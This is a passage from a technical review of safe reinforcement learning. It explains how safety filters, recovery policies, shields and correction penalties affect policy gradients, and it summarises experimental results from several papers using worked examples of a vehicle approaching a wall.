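A penalty on the correction restores the missing gradient. For a proposed speed u and an executed speed x, let the penalty be k·(u − x)², with weight k = 1. At 0.5 metres, u = 1.5 and x = 0.5, so the penalty adds −(1.5 − 0.5)² = −1 to the policy's objective. Since x doesn't change with u here, the derivative of this term with respect to u is −2·(1.5 − 0.5) = −2, so the policy learns to propose a lower speed. With a learning rate of 0.01, w falls by 0.01 and b by 0.02, which lowers the proposal at 0.5 metres from 1.5 to 1.475.

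A constant penalty for every intervention provides much less information. Proposals of 1.5 and 0.6 would both lose 1 point, so the slope is still zero for a deterministic policy with an accurate critic. A random policy can learn that lower speeds avoid the penalty only if it sometimes samples a speed that is low enough. If its proposals have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 per cent of them are low enough, but this falls to about 3 in 100,000 if the standard deviation is 0.25. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none. *Safety Filtering While Training* supports this with tests on real quadrotors.

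The learner can subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the policy's loss. If the penalty is in the reward, the critic learns to predict future corrections as well. A penalty in the loss applies only to the current action and falls to zero once the proposal reaches the edge of the safe set. Reward penalties don't solve the problem when the filter is part of the policy, because the gradient of the reward critic still has to pass through J.

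For this case, Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate penalty critic. It predicts the discounted sum of all future penalties from the proposed action, and its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the filter. Suppose the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall, always proposes 1.5 metres per second, and ends its episode at the wall. The filter makes no correction at 2 metres, so a penalty in the loss has no effect there. But the vehicle will be at 0.5 metres on the next step, where the correction is 1.0. With γ = 0.9, the penalty critic predicts 0.9·(u − 0.5)² for a speed of u at 2 metres. The slope at u = 1.5 is 1.8, so the policy learns to slow down one step earlier.

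Imitating the replacement is closely related to penalising the correction. An imitation loss raises the probability of the executed action, usually by minimising −log π(x | s). For a normal distribution with mean u and a fixed standard deviation σ, this equals (u − x)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, which is the squared correction penalty with weight 1/(2σ²). With σ = 0.5, the weight is 2 and the gradient is −4. This is the same score that made recording the executed action harmful, but here it is not multiplied by an unreliable advantage, so it always points towards the safe action.

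Markgraf and colleagues tested these options on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and managing a building's energy use. They used A2C and TD3 (an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy) and trained each version seven times.

Without penalties, TD3 performed similarly on the pendulum whether the filter was in the environment or in the policy. On the other three tasks, it did clearly better with the filter in the environment, while several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. This fits the prediction about aliasing. With the filter in the policy, both the penalty critic and the penalty in the loss improved results on all four tasks. The penalty critic was better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where good actions often lie well inside the safe set. The penalty in the loss was better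 on the obstacle task, where the shortest route runs along the edge of the safe set and moving further inside has no benefit.

On every task, at least one of these remedies matched or beat TD3 with the filter in the environment and a reward penalty. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so they don't show how well a designer would do by trying only one weight. On the pendulum, a large reward penalty made performance much worse. For A2C, the penalties helped a lot on the pendulum and the quadrotor, helped a little on the energy task and slightly reduced the return in the obstacle task.

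Training with the filter in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as long, because the learner had to compute the derivatives of an optimisation problem. A sensible first choice is therefore to leave the filter in the environment and add a modest correction penalty. Differentiating through the filter is worth trying if the policy is deterministic and the extra computing time is acceptable.

### Learning around a recovery policy

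A projection changes one action, usually slightly, whereas a recovery policy can control the agent for many steps and choose actions that the task policy would almost never take. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPO to this situation. Its recovery policy takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a safe region, defined by the height and tilt of its body, to bring the robot back upright.

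Importance sampling is the usual way to correct for another controller's actions. It weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. This fails if the recovery policy is deterministic, because it then has no probability density. If the recovery policy is stochastic, the ratio exists but can vary greatly because the two policies behave so differently.

SafeExplorer avoids the ratio. The log-probability of a whole trajectory is a sum of terms for the starting state, the dynamics, the recovery policy's actions and the task policy's actions. Only the last group depends on the parameters θ, so the others vanish when the learner differentiates. The gradient of the expected return is then the average of:

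(sum of ∇log π(a | s) over the steps inside the safe region) × (return of the whole trajectory)

Suppose the task policy controls steps 1 to 3 and the recovery policy controls steps 4 and 5. The learner uses only the scores of the first three actions, but the return includes the rewards from the recovery steps. If the robot falls at step 5, the update discourages the actions that led it out of the safe region. The formula gives an unbiased gradient for the two policies working together, but PPO's clipping and repeated use of each batch make the full algorithm approximate.

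Recording the recovery action as if the task policy had chosen it biases an on-policy update. Daneshmand and colleagues say that recording the task policy's ignored proposal at each recovery step also biases the update, but this is doubtful if the proposal is a fresh sample from the policy. The proposal has no effect on what happens next, so its term in the exact gradient averages to zero and adds only noise.

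If training leaves out the recovery steps, the policy also learns nothing about how to act outside the safe region. SafeExplorer adds an imitation loss for these steps, but only if the recovery succeeded. A recovery policy may fail, and copying a failed attempt could teach the robot to fall. A projection filter with a valid safety proof wouldn't need this condition, since all its replacement actions are safe.

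The third change gives the critic a direct target during recovery. Recovery steps earn no task reward, so if the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, the target for the state where recovery began is γ^k times the value of the state it returned to. With γ = 0.99, k = 20 and a value of 100 on return, the target is about 82. If the robot falls, the target is the discounted penalty for falling. These targets are exact only if the dynamics and the recovery policy are deterministic and the critic correctly estimates the value of the state the robot returns to.

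The experiments used three simulated walking robots and ten training runs per method. Two comparison methods use the same recovery policy as SafeExplorer and record the ignored proposals. One of these also subtracts a penalty of 1 at each recovery step. The table gives the average number of falls during training, with the final reward for Ant, the robot whose recovery policy was least reliable.

| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, Ant |
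|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Ignored proposals recorded | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Ignored proposals and constant penalty | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO, learned multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

The constant penalty made little difference on HalfCheetah and Ant and tripled the number of falls on Go1. PPO had 21 to 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer, not counting SafeExplorer's falls while training the recovery policy. Counting all of them toward a single training run reduces the ratio to about 21 on HalfCheetah, 2 on Ant and 3 on Go1. A designer who already has a recovery controller, or can use one for many tasks, would benefit more.

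In further tests, the unbiased gradient wasn't enough by itself. With an ordinary learned critic and no imitation, it gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. Adding imitation of successful recoveries raised the reward by 2,524 on Ant and 1,036 on Go1. Without imitation, no variant reached the target reward on Ant in more than two of ten runs. These results are good evidence that learning from successful replacements helps, at least where the recovery policy often fails.

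Imitation also improved the raw policy (the trained policy without its filter). With recovery switched off on Ant, SafeExplorer's policy still fell 90 times during the evaluation, but PPO's fell 939 times. On Go1, the recovery policy was still active in about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training, and the reward dropped without it.

The theory gives only a weak guarantee for the raw policy. If the raw policy spends a discounted share β of its time outside the safe region, its return differs from that of the combined policy by at most 2·r_max·β/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, once β reaches 1 per cent, this bound is at least as large as the greatest possible difference between two returns.

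### What a permissive filter preserves

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not permanently lower the return a learner can achieve, which engineers often worry about. "Perfect" means the same here as in FAITH, that the filter keeps the agent in the largest feasible set and changes only actions that could take it out.

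The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts in that set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter stay fixed. Three results follow. The agent never fails during training, whatever the policy proposes. Any algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter. If the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best any safe policy could achieve.

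The best return of any filtered policy equals the best return of any safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged, and it can't be higher because every filtered policy executes only safe actions.

A stricter filter can lower the return because it blocks some safe actions. With γ = 0.9, the example vehicle's best safe policy drives at 2 metres per second for five steps from 10 metres and earns a discounted return of 8.19. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 lets the vehicle cover at most half the remaining distance per step, so it slows down near the wall and earns 8.07. The loss is small here, but it would be much larger if the only route to a reward passed through states the filter forbids.

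Aliasing doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem shows that the filter doesn't remove the best solution, but aliasing can still stop a gradient method from finding it. The convergence result applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee, and deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually have none.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five training runs for each method. One filter simulates a backup policy before accepting an action, as in model predictive shielding. It allowed no violations in either of two tasks, and the trained policies earned at least as much reward as those from CPO and unfiltered SAC. The other filter used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method.

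These results and the theorem apply to the policy and filter together. At 0.5 metres from the wall, proposals of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 metres per second all earn the same reward after filtering, so a policy that proposes 2 can be optimal even though it crashes without the filter. Training with a perfect filter doesn't favour the safe proposal, which is why none of Yun and colleagues' quadrotor episodes was safe without the projection. Penalizing corrections does favour it, but also changes the objective, so the theorem no longer guarantees the best safe return for the original reward.

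### Removing the filter

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, offer a guarantee for the raw policy. Their algorithm, SAILR, hands control to a backup policy if the proposed action would raise the estimated chance of failure too far above that of the backup's action. In the learner's training data, however, the episode ends at the blocked action with a reward of −1. The agent therefore receives the penalty and loses all future reward, so the best policy for these data should strongly favor actions that won't be blocked.

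The main result concerns the policy after the filter has gone. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the trained policy is within ε of the best return in the altered data. Then:

failure probability of the raw policy ≤ failure probability of the backup + ε

loss of return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

Here the failure probability is discounted over time, the loss is measured relative to any comparison policy, and P is the probability that the filter would have interrupted that policy. With γ = 0.99, the return can be as high as 100. If P is 1 per cent, the first term of the loss is at most 2 points. If P is 50 per cent, that limit rises to 100 points, which is as large as the maximum return, so the bound excludes nothing.

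The safety bound is tight only if training is very accurate. If the backup fails 1 per cent of the time and ε = 0.02, the raw policy fails at most 3 per cent of the time. But 0.02 is one part in 5,000 of the maximum return. A policy within 1 point of the best return would normally count as excellent, but the bound would allow it to fail every time. All blocked actions also receive the same −1, so the learner can find a safe alternative only by sampling one. Wagener and colleagues nevertheless report that SAILR's policies performed well and ran safely without intervention in simulated robot tasks, with far fewer violations during training than standard methods.

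*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging result for agents trained to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. An agent wins by eating all its apples before its opponent does or by cutting the opponent off. At each crossing, the shield calculates each available corridor's lowest achievable probability of a collision in the near future and blocks the corridors where this probability is above a threshold.

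One study compared ordinary shields with "informed" ones, which also give the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action, the same as for losing a game. One agent received rewards that encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent. After 270,000 training steps, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training method | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
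|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. After training, all four versions performed about equally well with the shield on and never lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent trained without one won most often. Penalties closed less than half of the gap between this agent and the one trained with a strict shield and no penalty. Könighofer and colleagues found the same pattern, though less strongly, in a cautious agent that concentrated on eating apples. They conclude that the shield should stay on after training.

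Their explanation is that the penalty applies to choices that could lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent has difficulty connecting the penalty with the collision. The size of the penalty may also matter. With the strict threshold of 1 per cent, the agent loses 100 points for choosing a corridor with a 2 per cent risk of collision, although the expected loss from a collision is only about 2 points. A penalty that grows with the estimated risk would give the agent better information about how dangerous each corridor is.

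A penalty for a blocked action cannot replace experience of what happens after the action is taken. The unshielded agent often got into tight positions and had to learn how to escape from them. The shield kept the other agents out of most of these positions, so they had little practice at escaping when it was removed. Switching the shield off in some simulated training episodes could provide that practice, since collisions in a simulator do no damage.

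## Joining the three updates in one training loop

A training loop that uses all three rules has to choose one for each stored state, then merge the results into a single policy update. The pseudocode below combines the methods described so far to show one way of doing this with an off-policy learner. Published experiments support several of its parts but don't test the whole loop.

```
Start with a policy π, a reward critic Q, a safety critic Q_C,
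a multiplier λ = 0, a fixed filter and an empty buffer.
```

At each step:
 1. Propose     u = π(s) + exploration noise
 2. Assess      band of s = safe, risky or critical
 3. Filter      x = filter(s, u) if s is critical, otherwise x = u
 4. Execute     x, then observe reward r, harm and next state s′
 5. Store       s, u, x, r, c, s′ and the band,
                where c = harm + (u − x)²

Then draw a batch from the buffer:
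 6. Critics     x′ = π(s′), filtered if s′ is critical
                move Q(s, x) towards r + γ·Q(s′, x′)
                move Q_C(s, u) towards c + γ·Q_C(s′, π(s′))
 7. Policy      add up one gradient per state, with p = π(s):
                  safe      ∇Q(s, p)
                  risky     ∇[Q(s, p) − λ·Q_C(s, p)]
                  critical  −∇(p − y)², y = filter(s, p) held fixed
                θ ← θ + η·(sum of the gradients)
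 8. Multiplier  every 200 policy updates:
                λ ← max{0, λ + β·(mean Q_C in risky states − L)}
 9. Labels      every 10,000 steps: recompute the stored bands
```

The buffer stores both actions because the two critics use different ones. The reward critic learns from the executed action, which produced the reward. The safety critic learns from the proposed action, and its cost includes the size of the filter's correction. Without that term, the safety critic would learn from collisions alone. The example vehicle never hits the wall while its filter works, so the critic would predict zero cost everywhere, and the penalty in risky states would disappear.

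In critical states, step 7 runs the filter again on the current policy's proposal. Suppose the buffer holds a replacement speed of 0.5 at 0.5 metres, but the policy now proposes a safe 0.3. Copying the stored action would push the speed back up, whereas the filter leaves 0.3 unchanged, so the gradient is zero. A filter that plans many steps ahead may be too slow to rerun on every batch. The learner then has to copy the stored replacement, which can cause this error.

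If the filter is fast, the agent can run it at every step instead of only in critical states, so that underestimating the danger doesn't switch the filter off.

### Order and learning rates

Each update starts with the critics because the policy update uses their gradients. The multiplier is updated after the policy because it should respond to the new policy's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam et al., 2024) uses the same order for a method that mixes two controllers, updating the critics, then the policy, and finally the mixing weight, so that the weight responds quickly to new information.

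The critics should learn at least as fast as the policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for both, which is a reasonable start. The multiplier should change more slowly, so that the policy has time to settle before the weight on cost changes again. The interval of 200 updates comes from SAC-ALaM.

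Updating the multiplier slowly helps only if a fixed multiplier lets the policy settle between the extremes. In the earlier speed example, reward and cost both rise linearly with speed, so any fixed multiplier other than 1.25 drives the vehicle to either full speed or a standstill. Slower updates only lengthen the swings between the two. SAC-ALaM's quadratic penalty works better in such cases.

The stored bands need refreshing as the critic and the policy change. If the bands use separate thresholds for entering and leaving, the learner must go through the steps of each episode in order. The 10,000-step interval between refreshes is a guess and should be shortened if a refresh changes more than a few per cent of the bands.

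### A batch with one state from each band

Gradients from different bands can cancel when the learner adds them. Suppose the proposed speed is 1.5 metres per second everywhere, and a batch contains one state from each band, with the gradients calculated in earlier sections. Each gradient is taken with respect to the proposed speed u = w·d + b, so it contributes d times its value to the gradient for w and its value to the gradient for b.

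| Distance | Rule | Gradient on speed | Contribution to w | Contribution to b | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Reward | +1 | +5 | +1 | +0.094 |
| 3 m | Reward minus penalty | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.050 |
| 0.5 m | Correction | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.005 |
| Sum | | | +2.2 | −1.6 | |

With a learning rate of 0.01, w rises by 0.022 and b falls by 0.016. The speed at 3 metres therefore increases by 0.022 × 3 − 0.016 = 0.050, although the penalised update for that state would have lowered it by 0.06 on its own. The correction at 0.5 metres has only a fifth of the effect it would have alone. The safe state has the most influence because it is furthest from the wall, and each state's effect on w is multiplied by its distance.

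One step in the wrong direction does not necessarily ruin training. The predicted cost rises with the speed at 3 metres, and the multiplier eventually grows. But the policy stays unsafe for longer, and an engineer who logs only the total gradient would not notice.

The next table compares three ways to reduce the conflict with the plain sum.

| Method | Change at 5 m | Change at 3 m | Change at 0.5 m |
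|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.094 | +0.050 | −0.005 |
| Critical state weighted 2.2 times | +0.010 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Projection between bands | +0.004 | −0.008 | −0.023 |
| Separate w and b for each band | +0.260 | −0.060 | −0.025 |

Class weights are the simplest option, since they only multiply each band's gradient by a constant, but their useful range can be narrow. In this batch, the speed at 3 metres still rises if the critical state's weight is below 2, and the vehicle also slows at 5 metres if the weight is above about 2.34. The right weights change as the policy does, so a designer would have to adjust them during training.

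Gradient projection adapts by itself. Using the formula from PCRPO, the learner removes the part of the reward gradient that opposes the penalised gradient or the correction, and the part of each of those that opposes the reward gradient. All three speeds then move in the right direction. But the learner has to treat the bands separately. If it adds the penalised gradient and the correction together before projecting the total against the reward gradient, the speed at 3 metres still rises by 0.027, because an improvement at 0.5 metres can offset the rise.

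Separate heads give each band its own output layer on a shared network. The vehicle would have three pairs of w and b, so no update could affect another band. In a real network, the heads still share their earlier layers, so some interference remains. The agent also needs the danger score to choose a head whenever it acts, and a wrong score makes it use the wrong head. The proposed speed can jump where two bands meet, and the critical head may have very little training data.

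A more expressive policy can represent fast driving far from the wall and slow driving near it, but extra parameters don't necessarily stop one state's update from affecting others. If the vehicle's policy also had a d² term, the same batch would still raise the speed at all three distances, because the 5-metre state would dominate the new parameter even more. The policy needs features that each respond to a narrow range of distances. A neural network can learn such features, but may not have them early in training.

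Projection between bands is probably the best method to try first on an existing network, because it changes neither the architecture nor how the agent acts. It requires a separate gradient calculation for each band.

### Balancing the training data

Real experience is less balanced than this batch because the vehicle makes most of its moves from safe states. *ABot-N1* (2026), a paper on a navigation model for robots, addresses a similar imbalance by drawing a fixed number of training prompts from each danger zone.

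The model receives camera images and marks the point in them where the robot should go next. Its last training stage uses GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's mean and standard deviation. The reward combines terms for valid format, closeness to the target, and clearance from places the robot must avoid, such as obstacles and traffic lanes. The clearance penalty is constant outside a safety margin and grows exponentially inside it.

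The zones depend on the average clearance of a prompt's sampled answers. Safe prompts lie outside the margin, critical prompts lie inside it, and danger prompts lie deeper. The critical zone is therefore closer to what this scheme calls risky. The researchers discard prompts deeper than the danger zone because their penalties vary too much. If the penalty grows exponentially at a rate of 2 per metre, going half a metre deeper multiplies its slope by 2.7 and its variance by 7.4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the reward for approaching the target would hardly affect the scores.

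The method samples the remaining safe, critical and danger prompts in the ratio 5:3:2. The paper justifies this mix by requiring the total signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients to exceed a minimum. But a batch of only safe prompts would meet that condition most easily, because safe prompts have the highest signal-to-noise ratio. The paper argues separately for including danger prompts, on the grounds that only their steep penalties push the policy firmly away from hazards. The 5:3:2 ratio is an empirical choice.

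The 5:3:2 ratio would not transfer to the vehicle, because summing the three example gradients in that ratio would raise the speed at all three distances. Discarding the deepest prompts also deprives the model of practice in the worst situations. *ABot-N1* uses the same reward in every zone, so it supports balancing the data but offers little evidence about switching update rules.

### Switching abruptly or gradually

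With hard thresholds, two nearly identical states can receive opposite updates. If the slopes of reward and cost are the same on both sides of the 4-metre threshold, the vehicle's gradient jumps from +1 just outside it to −0.6 just inside. A designer can remove this jump by increasing the penalty gradually, from nothing at 4 metres to its full weight at 2 metres, but the penalty is then weaker between those distances. At 3 metres, the gradient would be 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = +0.2, so the vehicle would still speed up there until the multiplier exceeded 2.5.

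In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) argue for gradual switching because of gradient variance. They start from a hard switch, in which the learner looks back at each step of a recorded episode and checks whether harm followed. If so, the update for that step reduces cost. Otherwise, it increases reward.

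Suppose harm follows an action 20 per cent of the time, the action's reward value is 10 and its weighted cost is 5. The hard switch uses +10 in four cases out of five and −5 in the other, which gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 6. If the learner instead weights the two values by their probabilities, it uses 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 every time. This keeps the average update the same and removes the noise from chance outcomes.

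This argument is correct for a switch based on outcomes, but it applies much less to the three-level scheme, which switches on a predicted danger score. With a fixed critic, the same state always gets the same rule, so there are no chance outcomes to average over. The choice of rule becomes noisy only when the critic's predictions fluctuate near a threshold, and a gap between the entry and exit thresholds already reduces this noise.

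The practical algorithm, Objective Suppression, doesn't know the true probabilities. It uses the safety critic's prediction in their place:

weight on reward = exp(−κ·(sum of predicted costs))
weight on each cost = w_i·(predicted cost i)

The constant κ controls how quickly danger suppresses the reward. At a total predicted cost of 0.5, the reward keeps 61 per cent of its weight with κ = 1 and 22 per cent with κ = 3. Each cost's weight is proportional to the predicted cost, so the cost term grows with the square of the danger and is tiny when danger is low. The ratio of the two weights acts as a multiplier for each state and action, with no extra network to train.

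The experiments combined this objective with Recovery RL, so a recovery policy could also override dangerous actions. The figures below are averages over five runs for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and three for Safe Bench, a driving simulator.

| Task | Method | Reward | Collisions | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 (collapses) |
| Ant | With suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
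| Ant | With suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |
| Safe Bench | Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 (leaving the lane) |
| Safe Bench | With suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

Suppression reduced collisions on both tasks. On Safe Bench, it also reduced the reward by a third, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a small decrease. On Ant, the κ setting that suppresses reward more strongly had more collisions, so stronger suppression does not always make the policy safer. In simulations based on the researchers' own driving data, the collision rate improved by only 2 per cent over Recovery RL, though harsh braking improved by 38 per cent. None of these tests included the hard switch, so they don't show whether lower gradient variance caused the improvement.

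### Blending two controllers

Other methods blend actions instead of update rules. The agent executes a weighted average of the learning policy's action and a safe controller's action.

Tian and colleagues call their version RL-AR. Its safe controller plans ahead with an approximate model of the system. A small network sets the safe controller's share of the action in each state. This share starts close to 1 in every state, and training adjusts it to maximise the predicted return of the blended action. The buffer stores the safe controller's action, so the learner has to solve each planning problem only once.

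The share therefore depends on how well the policy has learned to act in a state, rather than directly on how dangerous the state is. In a familiar but dangerous state, the agent may rely almost entirely on the learning policy. Tian and colleagues argue that rarely visited states keep a high share because they seldom appear in the updates. But one network produces all the shares, so training in familiar states can also lower them elsewhere, just as an update at 5 metres changes the vehicle's speed at 3 metres.

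In simulations of two models of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor and a cart balancing a pole, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any task. Averaged over five runs, SAC failed in 19 to 99 of these episodes, depending on the task, and CPO in 8 to 100. The planner alone never failed either, which means much of the early safety comes from the planner and its model. When the researchers changed the simulated patient, failures began only once two parameters had both fallen to about three eighths of their values in the planner's model.

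Cao and colleagues base the blend on danger. Their system, AutoSafe, computes a safety margin m that is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The safe controller's share is:

share = (exp(p·(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

AutoSafe gradually increases the controller's share of the action as the agent nears the boundary of the safe region. The learned number p sets how late this increase comes. Halfway to the boundary, the share is 38 per cent with p = 1 and 8 per cent with p = 5. At the boundary it is always 100 per cent, so the agent executes only the safe action.

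This reduces the loss of gradient that Markgraf and colleagues studied, though the gradient still falls to zero at the boundary. If the safe controller's share is 38 per cent, the policy still receives 62 per cent of the critic's gradient, in every direction. Exploration noise shrinks by the same factor, so the agent explores less as danger rises.

The hard rule at the boundary is necessary because a weighted average of two actions isn't always safe. At 0.5 metres, averaging a proposed speed of 1.5 with a safe speed of 0 gives 0.75, and the vehicle crashes. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, averaging a left turn with a right turn could send it straight into the obstacle.

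Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with SimplexRL, which uses the same safe controller but switches to it abruptly. A higher threshold makes both methods intervene earlier. Their main results use a threshold of 0 on two tasks and 0.5 on the other two, so the table below compares the methods at equal thresholds. Each cell gives the return, followed by the number of violations, averaged over five runs.

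| Task | Abrupt, 0.5 | Gradual, 0.5 | Abrupt, 0.75 | Gradual, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 419, 0 | 475, 0 | 431, 0 | 469, 0 |
| Blood glucose | −126, 0 | −134, 0 | −129, 0 | −140, 0 |
| Quadrotor | 18, 50 | 741, 0 | 23, 0 | 694, 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,881, 0.2 | 2,015, 0 | 1,970, 0 | 1,479, 0 |

The gradual method did far better than abrupt switching on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the better method changed as the threshold rose, and results varied widely between runs. Abrupt switching earned higher returns on the glucose task at every threshold, but switching may not be the cause. At a threshold of 1, the safe controller acts all the time in both methods, so their returns should match, but they differed by 12 points.

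Another test on the cart shows why abrupt switching can fail. The safe controller always steered towards the centre, but the task's target was up to 0.2 metres from the centre. With abrupt switching and an off-centre target, the controller's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's error rose sharply. The gradual method kept reducing its reliance on the controller. In three runs on a real cart, AutoSafe also improved while staying safe.

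SimplexRL, as described, doesn't learn from corrections. The results are good evidence against abrupt switching without such learning, but they don't show that the full three-level scheme would fail in the same way.

### A soft penalty with a hard filter

The closest of these methods to the combined loop comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*. It is for problems where the agent can't observe the full state, such as insulin dosing after a meal the controller doesn't know about. From a short window of recent observations and actions, a model predicts the risk ρ, between 0 and 1, that each available action will soon cause a violation. The method uses ρ in three places:

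1. During training, the agent receives r − λ·ρ in place of the reward r.
2. Several critics value each action. The agent combines the highest and lowest estimates as (1 − ρ)·highest + ρ·lowest.
3. The agent picks the action with the best combined value among those with ρ of at most 0.25. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest risk.

The filter greatly weakens the second use. Any action that passes has a risk of at most 0.25, so the highest estimate always gets at least 75 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate the agent uses to choose between permitted actions is never mostly cautious.

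In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the method kept adults' blood glucose within the target range 82.0 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for PPO. However, adults' glucose was dangerously low 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent under PPO. For adolescents, the method did better than PPO on both measures. The method took about a tenth as long to run as a planner that tracks the hidden state explicitly.

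On the navigation task PointGoal1, the method had a mean cost of 37 and a reward of 5.4, compared with 110 and 11.4 for PPO. The paper's normalised scores imply a cost limit of 25, so the policy still exceeded it by almost half. On PointCircle1, the cost was more than four times the limit. Liu and colleagues emphasise the ratio of reward to cost, where their method came first on both tasks, but this ratio doesn't show whether a policy stays within the cost limit.

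With the penalty weight λ set to 0, which removes the soft penalty but keeps the filter, the agent earned a moderate reward at a relatively high cost. Values from 0.05 to 0.20 balanced reward and cost better, although the effect of raising λ was uneven. These results support using a penalty even when a filter is present.

The glucose tests also show why the fallback rate is worth logging. The predicted risk was above 0.25 in 47.6 per cent of steps. If that figure is the risk of the chosen action, then no action passed the filter in almost half the steps, and the fallback determined the action.

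### What to log during training

Most of the ways the combined loop can fail don't show up in return and average cost alone. For each failure, the table lists a more specific measurement and the first remedy to try.

| Failure | What to log | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from safe states undo the others | Change in the proposed action after each update, by band, on a fixed set of states | Project the gradients between bands |
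| The filter hides danger from the safety critic | Predicted cost in risky states, alongside the correction rate | Count corrections as a cost |
| Dangerous states get the plain reward update | Share of harmful episodes with no risky or critical label beforehand | Lower the lower threshold |
| The rule changes back and forth | Number of band changes per episode | Widen the gap between the entry and exit thresholds |
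| Stored bands are out of date | Share of bands that change at each refresh | Refresh more often |
| The multiplier oscillates | Multiplier and predicted cost on the same time axis | Add a quadratic penalty |
| The agent stops doing the task | Return and multiplier in risky states, by distance from the hazard | Cap the multiplier |
| The policy relies on the filter | Rate and average size of corrections | Increase the weight on the correction update |
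| The filter finds no safe action | Share of filtered steps that use the fallback | Lower the upper threshold so that the filter acts earlier |
| Interventions destabilise the reward critic | Critic error, separately for filtered and unfiltered steps | Blend in the safe action gradually before the boundary |

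## What experiments show about sample use and safety

An engineer can use a training log to find a fault in one run, but has to compare whole methods to decide whether switching update rules is worth the trouble. Published comparisons often mix up several kinds of improvement.

### Sample efficiency

A method's sample efficiency depends on how many environment steps it needs to find a single policy that reaches a stated return and meets a stated cost limit. For the example vehicle, the target might be a discounted return of 8, just below the 8.19 of the best safe policy, with at most one crash in 100 trips. If a method reaches a return of 8 after 50,000 steps but exceeds the crash limit until step 200,000, it needed 200,000 steps.

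Fewer training steps do not always mean less computing time. A filter that plans ahead may halve the number of steps but make each step five times slower, so training takes 2.5 times as long. Violations during training measure the harm done before the agent reaches the target performance, which matters most when it learns on a real machine. Final safety is the failure rate of the finished policy. A policy trained with a filter has two such rates, one with the filter on and one with it off.

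### Why switching might save or waste steps

Switching update rules by state could save samples by reducing the gradient conflict that makes some of CRPO's alternating steps undo each other. In states far from danger, the update uses only the reward, so no cost term opposes it. Some conflict remains because the updates for safe and dangerous states change the same policy parameters.

A filter can also keep episodes from ending early. Suppose the vehicle has to stop at the wall, load a parcel and drive back. The starting policy crashes on its seventh step, so 7,000 steps of training repeat the same drive to the wall 1,000 times and include no loading or returning. If a filter stops the vehicle at the wall, the episode continues and the learner can start on the rest of the task.

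The same filter can waste samples by limiting exploration. If it blocks a safe shortcut, training will never reveal how much reward the shortcut offers. Data from critical states also become scarce as the policy improves. If 1 per cent of stored steps are critical, a random batch of 256 contains fewer than three on average, and about 8 per cent of batches contain none. The correction update then has little data to use unless the learner draws more critical samples.

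### Collecting more data when reward and cost conflict

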